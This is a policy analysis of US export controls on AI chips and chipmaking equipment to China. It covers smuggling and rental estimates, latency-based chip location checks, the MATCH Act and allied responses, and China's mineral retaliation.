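ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have obtained since 2020. It measures them in H100-equivalents, which compare the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
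| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. On the median figures, smuggled or rented chips make up more than half of it.

The most detailed study of smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, gives a higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the number in two ways. One calculation starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, allows for false allegations, and scales up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The results were 530,000 and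 700,000, but both ranges are so wide that the agreement is weak evidence. The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch puts at between 10% and 80%. The similarity to ChinaTalk's figure is also weak confirmation, because both studies draw on an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing processors, roughly 50,000, went to China, and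 Epoch allows that none may have.

When senators questioned him about Megaspeed on 3 December, Huang said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspections left the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not believed that Megaspeed was sending chips to China, but accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country. In May 2025, when Anthropic cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesman had dismissed them as "tall tales".

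Trade records also suggest large shipments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion fits with smuggling but doesn't show what was shipped.

Huawei also obtained dies made by TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found one when it took apart a Huawei Ascend processor. A Chinese designer called Sophgo had ordered chips that matched Huawei's, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei. At two dies per chip, that is enough for a million Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk rates a 910C at about 0.77 of an H100, so the dies could provide up to 770,000 H100-equivalents, before packaging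 losses. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips. The table therefore overstates what China can make for itself, because ChinaTalk counts Ascends as Chinese chips regardless of who made the dies.

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes fabs presume an advanced chip is controlled unless they have good evidence otherwise. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a fab can overcome that presumption when it works for an unapproved designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

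### Renting the chips instead

Until that November rule, a Chinese company could generally rent chips it was not allowed to import. Carnegie describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. ChinaTalk doubts they can use distant chips for large training runs, given the delay in sending data back and forth. This seems too pessimistic. Training needs fast links between the chips in a data centre, but a developer in Beijing can start the job and collect the results over a much slower connection, as Alibaba and ByteDance appear to be doing.

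According to BIS (2026), the rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipments. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there. The rule also applies if the operator later changes how it uses the chips. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across linked data centres. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be nearly fifty times the threshold.

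Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies. It is too early to see the effects.

### Tracking the chips

Smuggling is hard to detect partly because chips change hands so often. A server may pass from its maker to a distributor, a reseller and a customer, and BIS has few inspectors to follow it. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors say the defendants shipped servers to China and replaced them with dummies bearing the right serial-number stickers.

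They describe a method that doesn't rely on anyone's eyesight. Advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

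Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets its reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 km of the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, where a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, since a roundabout network route also causes delays, but it would give investigators a reason to check the chip.

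Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's profits. The method can't detect chips in a warehouse or a shipping container, and a smuggler who controlled a trusted server could fake the measurements. Researchers at CSET compared it with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than the method did, though CSET would still use them to follow up on suspicious results.

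Nvidia has developed location software called Fleet Intelligence, but introduced it as an opt-in service, which smugglers are unlikely to use. The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose signal-based checks, on-site audits or other methods. When senators introduced the bill in 2025, it also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

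How much the law achieves could depend on the choice of method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be unannounced. The Supermicro case shows that people with advance notice can set up dummy servers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

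The AI Overwatch Act covers chip sales that the government itself approves. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced AI chips for China. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale, much as it can with arms exports. The bill would also make it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their data centres in friendly countries. If it had been law in 2025, Congress could have voted on the H200 sales before any chips left. Neither the Chip Security Act nor the AI Overwatch Act would do much about rented compute, which is the largest source by ChinaTalk's figures. Rented compute depends for now on a BIS rule that a later administration could withdraw.

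## How have allies, equipment makers and China responded to equipment controls?

The United States can cut off most of the world's best AI chips by regulating a few American designers, but it can't do the same with chipmaking equipment because no American company makes immersion or EUV lithography machines. ASML sells almost all the immersion machines, and Nikon of Japan sells the rest. In etching and deposition, Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials, so a Chinese fab that loses its American supplier can often order a Japanese machine instead.

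The United States has some leverage over foreign chipmaking machines because they contain American parts. ASML's light sources, for example, come from a subsidiary in San Diego. The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 was broad enough to cover nearly any chipmaking machine in the world, but BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own equipment controls. Much of the debate since then has been about whether those controls are strict enough.

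### The Dutch and Japanese controls

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. The first Trump administration objected, and in 2019 the Dutch let the licence lapse. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) treats the US-Dutch talks over the licence as the precedent for all of Washington's later requests to its allies.

Immersion machines were harder to agree on, since ASML was already selling them in China. CEPA, a European affairs think tank, described the Dutch as eager to please their ally but resentful of what they saw as American bullying. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 without publishing its terms. From 1 September 2023, a new Dutch rule required ASML to obtain a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) describes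 the rule as coordinated with the other two governments.

The Dutch list left out two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, although fabs can also use them for multi-patterning. In October 2023 BIS restricted shipments of both to advanced fabs. Several Dutch parties complained that the US had changed the rules unilaterally, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. Less than a year later, the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing, which gave it back the decision on each sale. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied", Reuters reported.

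The Dutch would not restrict maintenance as tightly. In April 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to send officials to the Netherlands to press for an end to servicing, according to Fortune (2024). Two years later the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service even models they could no longer sell in China, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

ASML's sales in China grew while these rules were tightening, from €2.9 billion in 2022 (14% of revenue) to €10.2 billion in 2024 (36%), according to its annual reports. That is much faster than the 50% growth McGuire cites for ASML and Tokyo Electron together, and the annual reports are the more reliable source. Chinese fabs were buying ahead of restrictions they expected, and ASML was filling old orders. China's share of revenue was still nearly a third in 2025, but ASML expects it to be about 20%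 in 2026.

Japan's controls took effect in July 2023. They cover 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition and etching. Exporters need a licence for each sale unless the buyer is in one of the friendly countries on an exempt list. The government did not name China and said it had no particular country in mind. Tokyo Electron has mostly kept out of the public argument and sold what Japanese law allowed. In the spring quarter of 2024, almost half its revenue came from China.

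Japan had reason to be cautious about tightening its controls further. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned of severe economic retaliation if Japan placed more restrictions on equipment sales and servicing. Toyota, which depends on Chinese minerals for its cars, privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to them. The Trump administration was less patient with allies than the Biden administration had been. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that allies were undermining US controls by "backfilling", meaning that their companies supplied what American ones could not, and threatened that the US would act alone.

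### The Korean fabs in China

South Korea presents a different problem because its two big memory companies buy the restricted machines. Samsung makes a large part of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi. Without American equipment and spare parts, those fabs would fall behind and eventually stop production. World memory prices would rise, and Chinese rivals would gain some of Samsung's and SK Hynix's customers.

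BIS therefore gave both companies a one-year exemption in October 2022. A year later it made them "validated end users", a status that let them import approved equipment indefinitely without separate licences. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the fabs needed to keep running, but not equipment for expanding them or upgrading their technology. BIS estimated that this would add 1,000 licence applications a year. In December 2025 it compromised by approving each company's equipment needs for the whole of 2026 at once.

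Annual approval gives Washington a regular chance to stop upgrades but makes it hard for the companies to plan a fab that should run for decades. The policy also carries some risk for the controls, because it leaves good machines and the people who know how to use them in China. Seoul has some bargaining power because the US needs the two firms' co-operation to keep high-bandwidth memory from Huawei.

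### Do American companies lose sales for nothing?

American toolmakers have complained since 2022 that unilateral rules cost them business without depriving China of anything. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, told BIS in early 2024 that foreign competitors could still sell unlisted equipment to advanced Chinese fabs and send engineers to maintain it. SEMI, the trade body for equipment and materials suppliers, also asked for controls that allies would share. Its members include ASML, Tokyo Electron and their American rivals, so it has little reason to want stricter rules for everyone.

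The best test so far is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. It covers monthly exports from the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia from January 2017 to August 2024. The paper matches 32 customs categories, covering chips, equipment and materials, to four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023. It then compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of products, and to destinations, that the controls did not affect.

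To see how this works, suppose that Japan's exports of controlled machines to China rise by 83%, while exports in the comparison group rise by 10%. The estimated effect of the controls is:

1.83 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = 66%

The actual calculation also adjusts for anything that affected Japan's overall trade with China in a given month, such as exchange-rate changes, and for changes in Japan's exports of a product to all countries.

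Bonnet and colleagues found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21% but had no statistically significant effect on US equipment exports. Equipment exports to China from the other countries rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, which implies a starting level of around $17 billion. Exports rose by 139% from the EU and 65% from Japan. The increase appeared about eight months after a new round of controls and persisted. The November 2023 round had a much larger effect (74.2%) than the October 2022 round (28%).

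Bonnet and colleagues conclude that China turned to other suppliers, which partly supports the toolmakers' complaint. But customs categories at this level of detail group lithography machines with etching and deposition machines. The EU's exports are largely ASML's, and American companies had no lithography sales to lose to it. Japan's 65% increase is better evidence of backfilling, though some of it may be stockpiling by fabs that expected allied controls to follow. Singapore's exports also rose, and Applied Materials has a large factory there, so part of the gain by "third countries" probably went to American companies.

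Company results also suggest that American firms lost potential growth more than existing sales. Applied Materials' sales to China rose from about $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in October 2022 to about $10.1 billion two years later, since it could still equip fabs that made older chips. When BIS introduced its affiliates rule in 2025, the company estimated that the rule would cost it $600 million the following year, or about 2% of its revenue. The complaint is most convincing for etching and deposition machines at China's advanced fabs, which the Americans had to leave and Tokyo Electron did not. It doesn't apply to EUV, because the Dutch also blocked sales and China got no machines.

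### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 2 April 2026, would give the allies a deadline. Its original version covers any chipmaking equipment or component that China does not yet produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It explicitly names some machines, including all immersion DUV machines, however old, and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.

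The procedure has several steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, officials list the equipment and the Chinese fabs that it covers.
2. Meanwhile they negotiate with the supplier countries. By day 150 they must either certify that every one of them has matching controls or tell Congress which have not.
3. For any country that has not, the US extends its own controls to that country's machines. It can claim jurisdiction over the whole machine or restrict the use of American parts in it.
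4. If an ally later adopts equivalent rules, Washington may lift the US ones.

Officials can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in the second half of May 2027, or in August with the extension. The law would expire after five years. It exempts foreign companies' existing fabs in China, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix.

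Lobbying soon narrowed the bill. The table compares the original bill with the revised version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). CXMT is China's leading DRAM maker.

| | Original, 2 April | Rewrite, mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | No sales to Chinese-owned fabs anywhere in China | The countrywide restriction remains |
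| Cryogenic etching machines, used for flash memory | Countrywide restriction | Removed |
| Sales to restricted fabs | Denied for advanced Chinese-owned fabs and for companies tied to Huawei, SMIC and others | Foreign firms may not supply SMIC, CXMT and YMTC sites that American firms may not supply |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Denied | Needs a licence, without a policy of denial |

American toolmakers helped bring about this bill by complaining of unequal treatment, but its original version alarmed them too. Lam, one of the two companies that make cryogenic etching machines, would have lost sales along with Tokyo Electron.

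The change on servicing could matter more than removing any one machine from the list. Immersion machines need such regular maintenance that a ban on servicing them would begin to affect Chinese output within a year, far sooner than a ban on new machines. Under a licence system, the effect depends on how many applications BIS approves, and an administration that wanted to avoid friction with Beijing could approve most of them.

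The House passed its version of the annual defense bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). That month the Senate's managers planned to add the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts to theirs, according to a news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, withheld his approval until 3 December. It was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal cites a Bloomberg report that the text of the whole package was due within days, and describes the servicing clause as a licence requirement, in line with the April rewrite. Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill.

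### Europe's objections

The Dutch have opposed the bill since at least June, when their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised it with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). They object mainly on the principle that each country sets its own export rules, and in November a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

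IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The loss could be smaller, because ASML also sells China older "dry" lithography machines, which the bill does not ban countrywide. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster.

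At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on Politico. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with lenses and lasers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's were effective, with "no leakage". If leakage means illegal exports, he may be nearly right, although the presence of Zeiss lenses in a Chinese lithography machine remains unexplained. The bill's sponsors object mostly to sales and servicing that European law permits.

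The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of those sponsors, answers that US controls are stricter than allied ones and that allied companies have been replacing American tools. On this view, the bill applies the same rules to everyone, and allies can avoid US jurisdiction by adopting the rules themselves. CNAS replies to Dassen that Chinese engineers already learn from the machines foreign companies sell and service, so the current arrangement also helps China develop its own.

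CNAS is more sympathetic to another European grievance, that Washington was asking ASML to give up revenue in China while letting Nvidia sell AI chips there. Nvidia's withdrawal in November and the chip measures in the same defense package have weakened that complaint since April, though a later administration could license chips again.

The dispute might end as the earlier one over ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines did. Washington acted alone then too, and Dutch politicians protested, but the Dutch government later adopted much the same restriction under its own law. The MATCH Act would require considerably more, and the Dutch are still trying to stop it. Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington in the second week of December for what The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) calls a last-minute effort.

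### China's retaliation

Beijing's official statements rarely distinguish between chips and equipment. In July 2026, when the three bills were heading for the Senate's defense package, an embassy spokesman warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In April, another spokesman accused Washington of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade", a charge aimed specifically at the MATCH Act. Neither spokesman threatened a specific countermeasure.

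China's limits on minerals are more informative, because their timing often suggests what prompted them. China refines about 98% of the world's gallium and most of its germanium, which manufacturers use in radar chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses. It also dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that are essential for strong magnets.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before | Likely trigger |
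|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published its equipment rule three days earlier | Equipment |
| October 2023 | Export licences for more kinds of graphite | BIS revised both sets of controls three days earlier | Both |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | BIS restricted equipment, high-bandwidth memory and 140 companies the day before | Mostly equipment |
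| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | President Trump announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier | Neither |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | BIS issued its affiliates rule ten days earlier | Both, and other trade disputes |

Under China's October 2025 measure, which borrowed from US methods, a company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials were to review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or for the equipment that makes them.

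None of these five measures followed a restriction on AI chips alone, though timing is imperfect evidence and Beijing usually denies that it is retaliating. When the US restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the tariff fight was already under way and no separate mineral ban followed. Beijing may mind losing chips less than losing equipment, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips anyway, while Chinese fabs have no good substitute for many foreign machines.

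The damage has been limited so far. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete halt to China's gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, a tiny fraction of its output. Rare earths are a more serious threat, because carmakers and arms manufacturers can run short of magnets within weeks. This threat gave Beijing enough leverage to win a concession on export controls. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Washington suspended the affiliates rule, and China suspended its newest rare-earth controls and its ban on mineral exports to the US. The licences of April 2025 stayed in place. All the suspensions were set to end in November 2026.
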